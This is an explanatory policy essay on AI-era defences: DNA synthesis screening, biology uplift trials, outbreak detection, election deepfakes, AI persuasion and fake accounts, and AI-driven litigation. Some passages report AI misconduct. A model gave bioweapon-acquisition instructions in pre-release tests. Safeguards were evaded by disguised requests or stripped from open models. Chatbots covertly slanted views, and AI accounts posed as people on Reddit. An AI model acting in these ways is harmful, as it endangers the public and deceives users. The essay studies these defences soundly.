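US guidance on screening dates from 2010 and was voluntary at first, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026). In April 2024 the White House published a screening framework that required scientists with federal life-science grants to buy synthetic DNA and benchtop synthesis machines only from suppliers that followed it (*2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*). President Trump rescinded the order behind the framework in January 2025, and that May he ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. They missed the 3 August deadline, which left suppliers unsure what the standards were, according to the Arms Control Association's *Regulatory Gaps in Benchtop Nucleic Acid Synthesis Create Biosecurity Vulnerabilities*. More than 400 days after that order, Senator Ossoff's office was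 still asking in a 2026 letter whether a new framework existed.

| Place | Date | Measure | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | April 2024 | Screening as a condition of federal research money | Replaced |
| United States | 3 August 2025 | Deadline for a new framework | Missed by 15 months |
| United States | 5 November 2026 | New national screening policy | Issued; full force in October 2027 |
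| United Kingdom | October 2024 | Government guidance for suppliers and customers | Voluntary when issued |
| European Union | December 2025 | Screening duties in the Commission's proposed Biotech Act | Binding only once Parliament and member states adopt it |

The new American policy is much stricter than the old one. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, describes the main requirements in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Suppliers to federally funded scientists must check their customers, screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA) and keep records for at least eight years. They must use screening software verified by the standards institute NIST, which will also test software and suppliers with mock attacks. The companies that run the software must report flagged orders directly to federal authorities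 such as the FBI. New benchtop machines must block any job that verified software has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. Scientists who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, and a violation can count against their whole institution.

But the policy covers only recipients of federal research money. A supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening and can undercut competitors that do. Large American DNA companies have therefore endorsed a law that would cover the whole market. Members of both parties have introduced bills in both chambers, but Congress has passed neither, and both will expire unless they pass before the new Congress begins in January 2027.

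王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese account of a story in *Science*, quotes specialists who welcome the policy but see other gaps. Kevin Esvelt of MIT worries about buyers who split their purchases among several suppliers, so that no supplier sees everything they bought. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University says the rules omit the many benchtop machines already in use. The policy encourages but does not require manufacturers to buy back or exchange these machines. She also notes that people can modify DNA in many ways without ordering it from scratch. Drew Endy of Stanford University calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubts that NIST will get the money to do so much work so quickly.

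The delay gives sceptics of the resilience agenda a fair argument. DNA screening is cheap, has support from both parties and the industry, and is one of the few measures that Kapoor and Narayanan recommend by name. Yet the federal government missed its own deadline for writing the rules by 15 months, then issued them as executive policy that a later president can withdraw. In that period, it showed with Fable 5 that it could shut down an AI model within hours.

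Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that American rules could spread screening abroad faster than diplomacy would, because foreign suppliers may adopt it to keep selling to American customers. That incentive would be much stronger if the rules covered every American buyer.

### How much AI helps beginners in the laboratory

Screening would matter less if attackers lacked the skill to use the DNA they bought. Researchers have tested whether AI gives beginners that skill, and the results from written tests and laboratory work were very different.

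AI helps people a lot with written biology tasks. Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic asked volunteers to write plans for acquiring a biological weapon. People with only the internet scored 25% on average, and people with the model scored 63%. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), beginners with language models answered biology questions about four times as accurately as beginners without them.

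*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial of laboratory work. Between June and August 2025, 153 beginners attempted tasks that together resembled the process of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Some could use language models, while the others had only the internet. About four people (5.2%) in the AI group completed the whole process, compared with about five (6.6%) in the internet group.

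The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. For example, 69% of the AI group succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the internet group. None of these differences was statistically significant. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit. A dramatic benefit is unlikely, though, because if AI had tripled the completion rate, about 15 people in the AI group would have finished. The result is good evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's emphasis on tacit know-how, but the models tested are now well over a year old, and current ones are far more capable. Governments would learn more from repeating the trial with them than from another written test.

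Beginners may also be the wrong people to study. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* argues that the danger depends on whom the tools help most. If AI mainly helps trained biologists, the extra risk comes from a much smaller group, but its members already have some of the skill and perhaps a laboratory. Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, expects people to ask their biology questions of AI agents that run specialised design tools and explain the results. That could let people use the kind of tool that Microsoft tested even if they could not operate it themselves.

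### Detecting and slowing an outbreak

Some attacks could get past every control on materials, and those controls don't apply to natural outbreaks. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) treats screening, detection, readiness and response as parts of one defence. The last three may also discourage attacks, because a terrorist has less to gain from releasing a disease that the authorities can contain.

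One of the largest detection programmes is the National Wastewater Surveillance System, which the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) started in 2020. Infected people shed viruses into the sewers, often before they feel ill, so sewage can reveal an outbreak that doctors have not yet noticed. The system has covered about 40% of Americans and cost about $125 million a year, or roughly a dollar per person covered. In 2025 the Trump administration proposed cutting its annual funding to $25 million.

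The CDC says that wastewater test results arrive five to seven days after somebody flushes a toilet. If infections double every three days, they grow about fivefold in a week. The full delay in detecting an outbreak is longer, because enough people have to fall ill for the virus to show up in a sample.

The CDC also collects airport wastewater and nasal swabs from arriving travellers. In the winter of 2021–22, early in the programme, it found one Omicron subvariant of the coronavirus 43 days before anyone else in North America reported it. But laboratories were already looking for coronavirus. Federal Times' *The best way to counter bad artificial intelligence is using good AI* (2024) warns that existing systems are probably not equipped to catch a new pathogen designed with AI. Finding one requires sequencing all the genetic material in a sample and looking for anything spreading unusually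 fast, which costs more than testing for a list of known viruses.

Cleaner indoor air and protective equipment can help before anyone has identified the pathogen. Ventilation, filters and ultraviolet lamps remove or disable airborne germs of any kind. When cleaner air and protective equipment are used together, their effects multiply. Suppose each infected person would infect three others, cleaner air cuts transmission by 40% and respirators (close-fitting masks) cut it by half. Each infected person then infects 3 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.9 others, so the outbreak shrinks, although neither measure could have stopped it alone.

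Those percentages are only illustrative, and real trials of air cleaning have been less encouraging. A randomised trial of ultraviolet lamps in Australian care homes, published in 2025, found no clear reduction in respiratory infections in its main analysis, though a second analysis suggested a fall of about 12%. Residents can still catch infections in places without lamps, so cleaning the air in a whole city might work better, but nobody has tried it.

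Protective equipment works only if a country has it before the outbreak. In early 2020 the US national stockpile held about 12 million N95 respirators, while officials estimated that a severe pandemic could require 3.5 billion masks in a year. Reusable respirators would be a cheaper way to protect nurses, water engineers and others who cannot stay at home, because each one can last for months.

Vaccines take much longer. For Covid-19, 326 days passed between the publication of the virus's genetic sequence and the first authorisation of a fully tested vaccine. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine research, wants to cut this to 100 days by preparing designs, trials and factories in advance. Messenger RNA vaccines are the most obvious way to get there, because a manufacturer can adapt them to a new virus by changing the genetic sequence inside. But in August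 2025, the US health department cancelled 22 messenger RNA projects worth nearly $500 million.

### Why biology may favour the attacker

In cybersecurity, defenders' main advantage is that they can search their own systems for flaws before attackers do. Biology has only a partial equivalent. Suppliers can test their screening software, as Microsoft showed, but a government can't search the human immune system for flaws and fix them with an update. Even when scientists know which virus is coming, they need months to develop a vaccine and longer to vaccinate billions of people.

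A single failure also does much more harm when a disease is contagious. After criminals break into one hospital's computers, other hospitals have a chance to learn from the attack and install a fix. But if one supplier fills one wrong order and the buyer succeeds in making a contagious virus, people thousands of miles away may fall ill. A defence that stops 99% of attackers could therefore be excellent against toxins but inadequate against a pandemic.

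This argument applies only to agents that spread between people. Ricin and botulinum toxin, which Microsoft used in its test, don't spread this way. They could kill many people in one place, but ordinary medical care and police work could limit the damage. A contagious virus is difficult to make, hard to test in secret and likely to reach the attacker's own country. These obstacles may do more than any screening rule to explain why such attacks are so rare. They would not deter someone who wanted to kill as many people as possible, regardless of where the victims lived.

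How quickly defenders can slow the spread matters more than when a vaccine arrives. Infections that double every three days would in theory grow ten-billion-fold in 100 days, so the virus would run out of people to infect long before a vaccine arrived. If air cleaning, respirators and isolation stretched the doubling time to 30 days, infections would grow only tenfold. The 100-day vaccine goal is therefore a realistic defence against a fast-spreading virus only if those measures are already in place.

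The offence-defence balance in biology therefore depends partly on what governments have bought. With today's sewage tests, stockpiles and ventilation, a capable attacker with a contagious virus would probably have the advantage. That is a reason to spend more on defence, as Narayanan and Kapoor say, who note that governments have long underspent on preventing pandemics. This likely advantage also weakens their assurance that *existing* defences will be enough.

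### The case for safeguards in the models too

If defences around biology are unfinished and one failure could do enormous harm, AI companies have a good reason to stop their models from helping with the most dangerous work. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to beginners trying to make biological weapons. These safeguards address tacit know-how, which screening DNA orders cannot do. A model can also detect a request to make a virus more contagious more easily than it can detect phishing.

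Nouri (2025) replies in *To defend against malicious AI* that such safeguards help but have serious limits. In pre-release tests, Claude Opus 4 produced detailed instructions for acquiring dangerous viruses, even though Anthropic is among the most cautious companies. Users can disguise harmful requests, and anyone can strip the safeguards from a downloadable model. Most specialised biological design tools are open source and have no safeguards, according to Transformer, and Microsoft got past the screening software using only such tools. Nouri proposes putting AI in the DNA supply chain instead, where it could halt production when it detected a dangerous combination of sequences.

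These objections show that attackers can get past safeguards, as they can with DNA screening. But the two fail for different reasons, so an attacker who gets past one may still be stopped by the other. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that refusals slow casual wrongdoers, and an isolated beginner who wants a chatbot to teach him laboratory work fits that description better than a state weapons programme does. Safeguards are especially useful until October 2027, when the American screening policy takes full effect, and they will remain useful afterwards as long as private buyers and old benchtop machines are exempt.

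Legitimate biologists bear most of the burden of these filters. A filter that blocks questions about dangerous viruses will also block some people developing vaccines or tests for them, and delaying their work would weaken the response to an outbreak. Companies could reduce that burden by giving approved laboratories access to less restricted models, much as Anthropic did for software security with Project Glasswing. Approval would have to be quick and open to small laboratories abroad, since the first doctors to see a new disease may work far from the companies' usual partners.

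## Protecting elections and public debate from AI persuasion and fakes

A false story about a candidate needs people who are willing to believe it and pass it on. Kapoor and Narayanan think that willingness matters far more than how easily the story can be produced. The 2024 elections were the first large test of their view, because by then anyone could use AI to fake a picture or a voice. That January, the World Economic Forum ranked misinformation and disinformation as the world's most severe short-term risk.

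AI can fabricate media, hold conversations that change people's minds, and run networks of fake accounts that pass for a crowd of citizens. A defence against one of these dangers often does nothing about the others. Labelling fake videos, for example, doesn't protect people from a chatbot that misleads them in text.

### The election deepfakes of 2024

A deepfake is a realistic picture, video or recording made with AI, usually of a person doing or saying something they never did. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) reviewed every use of AI that WIRED magazine had logged in that year's elections around the world. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78 cases. For example, a Californian candidate with laryngitis openly used a copy of his own voice to talk to voters, and Venezuelan journalists used AI presenters to avoid government retribution.

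They estimated that content similar to the 39 deceptive cases would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars each to make without AI. Cruder fakes, such as a slowed-down clip that made Kamala Harris seem to slur her words, were also much more common. The News Literacy Project found seven times as many of them as AI fakes in misinformation about the US election.

The best-known AI fake was a recorded phone call in Joe Biden's voice that told people not to vote in the New Hampshire primary. According to PolitiFact, a New Orleans street magician made the audio in 20 minutes for $1. The Federal Communications Commission imposed a $6 million fine on the political consultant who had hired the magician, though a jury later acquitted the consultant of criminal charges. The commission could act quickly because rules against deceptive robocalls already existed and applied whether the caller used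 AI or hired an impersonator.

Kapoor and Narayanan measured what the fakes cost to make, which is little evidence of how many voters they influenced. A list of known fakes also leaves out any that nobody noticed. The researcher Daniel Schiff told PolitiFact that deepfakes seemed to stir up hostility between parties and cement misleading views of candidates. But nobody found enough fakes to decide elections, and that many would have been hard to miss.

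*Generative Propaganda* (2025) offers a different explanation for why deepfakes deceived fewer people than expected in 2024. It found that influencers and political consultants tended to make their use of AI obvious, or used it to flatter their own side, because they feared lawsuits and damage to their reputations. If that is right, the outcome depended partly on social norms, which can change much faster than the cost of reaching an audience.

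### AI advertising in the 2026 midterms

The norms seem to have weakened by the US midterm elections of November 2026. PolitiFact reported that campaigns were wary of a backlash against generative AI as late as 2025, but that the Trump administration's regular use of AI images helped make it normal. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found 33 ads made or enhanced with AI by May. It had found at least 164 by early September (*Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican*, 2026). By mid-October it had found 220, which had cost at least $137 million (Greenwood, *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*, 2026).

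In the Texas Senate race, a Republican group spent six figures on a campaign with a deepfake of the Democrat James Talarico singing a parody song in a dress (Washington Examiner, *AI deepfake ads invade midterm election campaigns*, 2026). No federal law regulates such ads (Dale Leal, *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign*, 2026). State laws vary so much that many AI ads carry no disclosure, according to *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI-generated political ads* (Franz and Ridout, 2026).

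In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that the ads achieved little. Spending on them had reached at least $187 million, about 90% of it by Republicans, who lost badly. If the ads had won over many voters late in the campaign, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

This argument rules out a very large effect but not a modest one, because Republicans might have lost by more without the ads, and polls go wrong for many reasons. The ads also don't test deception very well, because a singing Talarico is closer to a cartoon than to a forgery, and most viewers probably saw it that way.

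### Labels, watermarks and detectors

One defence against fabricated media is to make genuine media easier to verify. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose founders include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC, publishes a standard for this:

1. A camera computes a fingerprint of the picture, which would change if anyone altered a single pixel.
2. It adds details such as the time and the device, and signs the whole record with a secret key.
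3. Editing software adds a signed entry for each change.
4. A viewer's software checks the signatures and confirms that the picture still matches its fingerprint.

A valid signature shows who vouches for a picture, but the picture can still mislead, since anyone can photograph a fake on a screen. Signing can also fail, as it did in 2025, when Nikon revoked its certificates after a photographer got one of its cameras to sign an image that had no genuine record. More often, the record is lost because screenshots don't copy it and many social networks remove it. When The Washington Post uploaded an AI video with an intact record to eight platforms in October 2025, only YouTube told viewers that the video was artificial, and it put the notice in the description.

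Most genuine pictures still lack a record, so a missing one doesn't show that a picture is fake. This makes the standard much more useful to a newspaper deciding whether to print a photograph than to someone scrolling through a feed.

Watermarking labels the artificial content instead. In a common method for text, the AI system uses a secret key to split the possible next words into two halves at each step, then favours one half. Ordinary writing uses the favoured half about 50% of the time. If marked text uses it 70% of the time, a passage of *n* words lies about 0.4√*n* standard deviations above the level expected by chance. For 100 words that is four standard deviations, which ordinary writing reaches about once in 30,000 passages. For a 25-word social media post it is only two, which ordinary writing reaches about once in 44 posts, so a platform that relied on this test would wrongly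 accuse many people of posting AI text.

People can also remove a text watermark by using another model to rephrase the passage. Watermarking depends on the developer's cooperation, so people can easily avoid it by using an open-weight model.

Detectors work without anyone's cooperation because they look for traces that AI tools leave behind. They are trained on known fakes and get less accurate when the tools change. Open-source detectors scored roughly half as high on a test set of fakes that circulated in 2024 as they had on older tests. When fakes are rare, even a good detector can flag more genuine clips than fakes. If 1% of clips are fake, and a detector catches 95% of the fakes but also flags 5% of genuine clips, only 16% of the clips it flags will be fake.

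False alarms help politicians dismiss real evidence, an advantage researchers call the liar's dividend. In experiments with more than 15,000 Americans, Schiff and colleagues found that politicians could regain support by claiming that a written report of a scandal was fake, but that this did not work against video. As fakes improve, it may start to work against video too, and a signed recording would then be harder to disown than an unsigned one.

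The European Union's AI Act requires companies that offer generators of text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a machine-readable way. It also requires organisations that publish deepfakes to disclose them, with lighter rules for obvious satire and art. These requirements took effect on 2 August 2026, but a May compromise between EU lawmakers gave generators already on the market until 2 December to add the marks. A breach can cost a company €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

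It is too early to know how well companies comply. The law should help Europeans recognize AI content from honest advertisers, but people who want to deceive the public will use tools that leave no mark. Labels could even help those people slightly, because psychologists have found that when some headlines carry a warning, readers trust the others more.

### AI against champion debaters

Most of these tools do little about a chatbot that openly argues for something. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that, in experiments, AI-generated content could be as persuasive as human writing. By June, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues had evidence that it could be much more persuasive (*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, 2026).

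The researchers ran four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or human persuader, and rated it again. A typical conversation in the first experiment lasted 14 minutes. The researchers compared the results with those of people who had chatted with an AI about something non-political.

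| Persuader | Preparation | Average shift in opinion (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | Three hours of live practice | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | Chose the issues; about eight hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | About eight more hours studying the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 |
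| AI (first two experiments) | None | 13.9 |

Speed and volume explain most of the difference. The AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. It then made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from 37 without the limits.

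The inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as the accurate ones, and participants were almost completely unable to tell when their partner was making things up.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the non-political chat, AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence. When the researchers contacted people from the first three experiments again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human effect, originally 7.3 points, was no longer detectable.

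These results suggest two defences. Platforms could limit how much an automated account writes and how fast, which would remove most of the AI's advantage without anyone having to judge its opinions. The companies that build and run the chatbots also have to do more to screen out false claims, since readers can't do it themselves. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues tested this second defence in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory. AI could raise their belief in it as well as lower it. Instructing the AI to give only accurate information made it much worse at promoting the theories, and later corrections reversed the false beliefs.

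That instruction is a safeguard inside the AI system, and the resilience agenda treats such safeguards as secondary. It may be one of the better defences against AI persuasion, but it fails when the person running the model wants to deceive people.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Participants in these experiments had agreed to talk with an AI model, which voters usually haven't done. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) divides persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and then accepting it. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that AI models persuaded people better than standard campaign ads did, but that finding concerns only the second step.

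Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested secret persuasion on people using a chatbot for their own purposes. They randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. The first got a chatbot that secretly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second got an unmodified chatbot. The third got the unmodified chatbot and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation.

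Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. If the groups were equal in size, each had about 1,050 people, which makes an effect of 0.034 hard to distinguish from zero.

The experiment is reassuring about a company secretly slanting its chatbot on one dry subject that users seldom raise, but less so about subjects they raise every day. It suggests concentrating defences on conversations where somebody sets out to persuade, since those had ten times the effect and are also easier to regulate.

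Campaigns already hold such conversations. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, had a campaign that used chatbots to text voters, although he told CBS News in *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* that he was personally "pretty against AI". In one campaign Tadepalli describes, 1.7% of the voters who got such texts replied, and 10–20% of those stayed in touch with the chatbot for an hour or more. At those rates, a campaign that texted a million people would get 17,000 replies and at most 3,400 long exchanges.

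Warning people that a chatbot intends to persuade them can make them more resistant to it. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested disclosures on 60 British policy issues. This warning made the chatbot less persuasive on every issue, by an estimated 2 points even where it worked least well. Labelling the chatbot as AI had only a small effect, so the EU's rule that chatbots must identify themselves as AI may do little against persuasion. Requiring campaign chatbots to state their purpose looks more promising, although a covert operation would ignore both rules.

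### Fake accounts and proof of humanity

Covert operations use fake accounts to make an opinion look more popular than it is, or to pose as someone readers would trust. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) examines a discontinued experiment in which University of Zurich researchers secretly ran AI accounts in a Reddit debating forum. The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments, some in invented roles such as trauma counsellor. The forum's users did not know until the researchers told the moderators after the experiment had ended.

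Platforms find and remove networks of fake accounts mainly by looking at behaviour. Accounts that open in the same week, share devices, post the same links and are active during the same working hours probably have one owner, and the platform can delete them all at once. This works whether people or machines write the posts. AI can give every account its own writing style, which removes one clue, but device and payment clues remain.

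The known covert influence operations that used AI have had small audiences. In OpenAI's first report on them, in 2024, none of five operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale of reach. Tadepalli notes that some had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. This is good evidence that many operations are inept, but weak evidence that takedowns work, because the report could not include operations that nobody caught.

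In Romania, the authorities found a network of coordinated accounts too late to act before people voted, and the only remedy left was to cancel the vote. The constitutional court annulled the first round of the presidential election in December 2024, after intelligence services described a TikTok campaign for the surprise winner that involved about 25,000 accounts. Nobody has shown that the campaign decided the result or that it needed AI.

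Identity checks could stop such networks earlier, but they would reduce privacy. In 2007 South Korea began requiring users of large websites to verify their real names. The share of comments that were abusive fell by only about one percentage point, according to government figures. In 2011 hackers stole the personal details of 35 million users from one company, and a year later the constitutional court struck down the requirement.

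Newer proposals are meant to let people prove they are human without revealing who they are. An issuer checks once that an applicant is a real person who has no credential yet, then issues one. The person's phone can prove to a website that it holds a valid credential without showing which one. It gives each website a different pseudonym so that sites can't compare records, and each person gets only one account per site.

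The issuer still has to identify people at the start. The company World does this by scanning their eyes, and in 2025 a Kenyan court ordered it to delete the data it had collected in Kenya. People can also rent out their credentials. Renting enough for 25,000 accounts at $10 each would cost $250,000, which would deter a prankster but not a government. A reasonable compromise is to show readers which accounts are verified but keep verification optional, so that dissidents and whistleblowers can still post without it.

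### Training people to recognise manipulation

Prebunking means warning people about a manipulative technique before they meet it. In 2022 the psychologist Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues published a trial in which YouTube users saw, as an advertisement, a 90-second video about a technique such as scapegoating or emotional language. When tested within a day, viewers were about 5 percentage points more likely than others to recognise the technique. Later experiments by Rakoen Maertens and colleagues, with more than 11,000 people, found that the benefit of short texts and videos lasted about a month and faded mainly because people forgot the lesson, though a reminder helped.

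Longer courses seem to work better. In the Indian state of Bihar, more than 13,500 teenagers took part in a trial of media literacy classes lasting about 14 weeks. The classes improved pupils' ability to tell true from false information by about a third of a standard deviation, and the gains were still there four months later.

A video watched the day before an election is a cheap defence that reaches millions but has to be repeated, while a school course needs teachers and years of funding. Most of these trials measured how well people answered questions, which may not match what they believe or share at home.

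They also taught people to spot crude manipulation, whereas Hackenburg's AI persuaded people by supplying many plausible facts. A closer match is *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), which found that a short warning before a conversation with a persuasive AI gives some protection. Such warnings are worth using, but they should not make people distrust everything, because voters are also worse off when they dismiss accurate information.

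### Demand for misinformation, cheap persuasion and the press

Kapoor and Narayanan argue that policymakers focus too much on the supply of misinformation. People look for stories that fit their worldview, so a false story mostly reaches those who already agree with it, and crude fakes are good enough for them. AI makes such stories easier to produce but no easier to distribute. They think it is extremely hard to convince the other side of something false, with or without AI.

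This explains the deepfakes of 2024 well, but it fits persuasive conversation less well. Among participants who had opposed a policy before talking to Hackenburg and colleagues' AI, 48% ended up supporting it, compared with 24–34% of those who talked to humans. Changing an opponent's mind used to require a patient person, whose time costs £2.80 for a 14-minute conversation at £12 an hour. An AI can write its side of the conversation for perhaps ten pence. Earlier propaganda tools couldn't answer each person's objections at that price.

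The main obstacle to AI persuasion is still getting people to listen, as Simon (2026) argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*. This obstacle is much smaller for AI companies, because hundreds of millions of people already talk to their chatbots every week. The covert experiment suggests that a company would shift opinion on an issue by only about 1 point, but Donald Trump won Wisconsin in 2024 by less than 1 point. Independent tests for political slant would be a cheap precaution, and competition between several chatbots would limit any one company's influence.

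Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, counts building relationships as part of persuasion and thinks researchers understand AI's abilities in this area much less well than those in mathematics or cybersecurity. Results from eight weeks with an assistant are weak evidence of how an AI companion could influence someone who has trusted it for years.

If demand for misinformation is a large part of the problem, labels and takedowns can't solve it. Kapoor and Narayanan point to political polarisation and the collapse of newspapers' revenue, and conclude that better public information depends on rebuilding democratic institutions. This is why they include support for a free press in their first category of resilience measures.

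A trusted news organisation can also stop a particular fake. Days before Ireland's presidential election in October 2025, a fake bulletin in the style of the national broadcaster, RTÉ, showed the candidate Catherine Connolly withdrawing. She denounced it, news organisations reported that it was false, and she won easily. Irish voters who doubted the clip could check RTÉ. The United States has lost almost 40% of its newspapers since 2005, leaving many Americans without a local equivalent, and in 2025 Congress cancelled $1.1 billion already set aside for public broadcasting.

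A government that pays for journalism may try to control it. An independent fund with guaranteed multi-year budgets would reduce that risk. Rebuilding local reporting would still take years, and it would do little for committed partisans, who can already find accurate news but prefer something else.

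## Reforming courts and legal services

AI has made it easy to write a lawsuit, but somebody at the court still has to read it. Unlike a newspaper choosing how many stories to print, a court cannot decide how many cases people bring.

Lawmakers can respond by preserving the legal system as it is. People can also bypass it, as companies do when their contracts send customers' complaints to private arbitration. Reform keeps the courts' purpose of settling disputes fairly but changes rules that no longer serve it. Kapoor and colleagues prefer reform and cite bans on AI legal advice as an example of preserving the status quo for its own sake.

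### Why cheaper drafting may not mean cheaper justice

Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan make the detailed case for reform in *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper*, published on the legal website Lawfare on 12 February 2026. They distinguish what lawyers produce, such as motions and contracts, from what clients want, such as a settled dispute. AI makes the documents cheaper, but they see three bottlenecks that could keep the results expensive: licensing rules, the contest between opposing lawyers, and the time people need to read and decide.

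American states forbid anyone without a law licence from applying the law to a particular person's situation. This matters in debt cases, where more than 70% of defendants lose because they never respond. New York offers them a form with boxes to tick, but one of the defences listed is "laches", which means that the creditor waited unreasonably long. The non-profit Upsolve trained volunteers to help people fill in the form. A federal judge protected this work in May 2022, but an appeals court threw out that ruling in September 2025. Anyone who built an AI tool to do the same would run a similar legal risk.

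The contest between lawyers is a bottleneck because each side needs better work than its opponent. A standard economic model shows how this can cancel the savings from AI. Suppose a dispute is worth *V*, a unit of legal work costs *c*, and a side that does *x* units against its opponent's *y* wins with probability *x*/(*x* + *y*). If each side responds optimally to the other, each does *V*/(4*c*) units and spends *V*/4, regardless of *c*. If AI halves *c*, both sides do twice as much work, spend the same amount and still have an even chance of winning. The model ignores page limits, and it does not apply to work with no opponent, such as drafting a will.

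Something like this may have happened with discovery, the stage of an American lawsuit when each side can demand the other's documents. Computers made each document cheaper to search but also increased the number of documents, and lawyers could still make huge requests to run up an opponent's costs. Fortune 200 companies reported that their average litigation costs in large cases rose from $66 million per company in 2000 to $115 million in 2008. These figures are suggestive at best, since the companies had reason to complain and they stop in 2008. Curl and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence on discovery is limited.

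More recent figures also show that prices need not fall. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (Zhang, Esposito and Yang, 2026) reports that the largest US law firms' revenue grew 13% in 2025, although their billable hours barely rose. The paper suggests that clients move price-sensitive work to cheaper firms, which leaves expensive firms with work clients will pay more for. Much of this shift began before generative AI.

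Even if drafting legal documents were free, judges would still need time to decide cases. Arbel (2025), in *Judicial Economy in the Age of AI*, predicts two to five times as much litigation and warns that worse delivery of justice may offset the gains in access to it. Moving all US funding for civil legal aid to the federal courts would increase their capacity by at most 30%.

### The rise in people suing without a lawyer

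Zhang and colleagues model a person with a legal claim who can hire a lawyer, file alone or give up. As an invented example, suppose a lawyer costs $10,000 and wins half the time, while a person filing alone wins 20% of the time and puts in $2,000 worth of drafting work. Filing alone then makes sense for claims worth between $10,000 and about $27,000. If a chatbot reduces the drafting work to $500 worth, the range widens to between $2,500 and about $32,000. Without the chatbot, the new filers at the bottom of the range would have given up, and those at the top would have hired a lawyer.

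Federal courts have seen a large rise of this kind. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) examined about 2.8 million civil filings, excluding prisoners' petitions. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) tested a sample of 1,600 complaints (the documents that open a lawsuit) for AI-generated text.

| Federal civil courts | Earlier | Later | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plaintiffs without a lawyer | 11.3% of filings (2008 to November 2022) | 16.9% (to September 2025) | Cohen-Sasson |
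| Their filings per quarter | 4,152 | 6,423 | Cohen-Sasson |
| Filings by lawyers per quarter | 31,654 | 30,637 | Cohen-Sasson |
| Complaints containing AI text | 1% (2023) | 18% (early 2026) | Shah and Levy |

Even if the entire drop in cases filed by lawyers came from people representing themselves instead, that would explain less than half the rise in self-represented cases. Most of the new filers therefore seem to be people who would not otherwise have sued.

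AI may not be the only cause of the increase. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* points to growing household debt and to federal agencies that have stopped suing on behalf of consumers and victims of discrimination. But Zhang and colleagues found that the self-represented share had stayed between 9.5% and 12.1% for nearly two decades, including during the 2008 financial crisis. By 2025 it had risen 6.6 percentage points more than the share among prisoners, who have much less access to chatbots. Financial hardship is therefore unlikely to explain the whole increase, though the loss of agency lawsuits may explain part of the 2025 rise. The Georgetown response also questions the reliability of AI detectors, but Shah and Levy's detector flagged only one of 800 complaints from before ChatGPT, so false alarms seem rare in this kind of text.

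Cohen-Sasson flagged new complaints whose style suggested AI use. These looked more professional and cited more law than the others but won no more often, and courts dismissed 61% of them, compared with 54% of the others. People with weak cases may be more likely to use AI, and many recent cases are still open. If the win rate holds steady while filings rise, more people will win in total.

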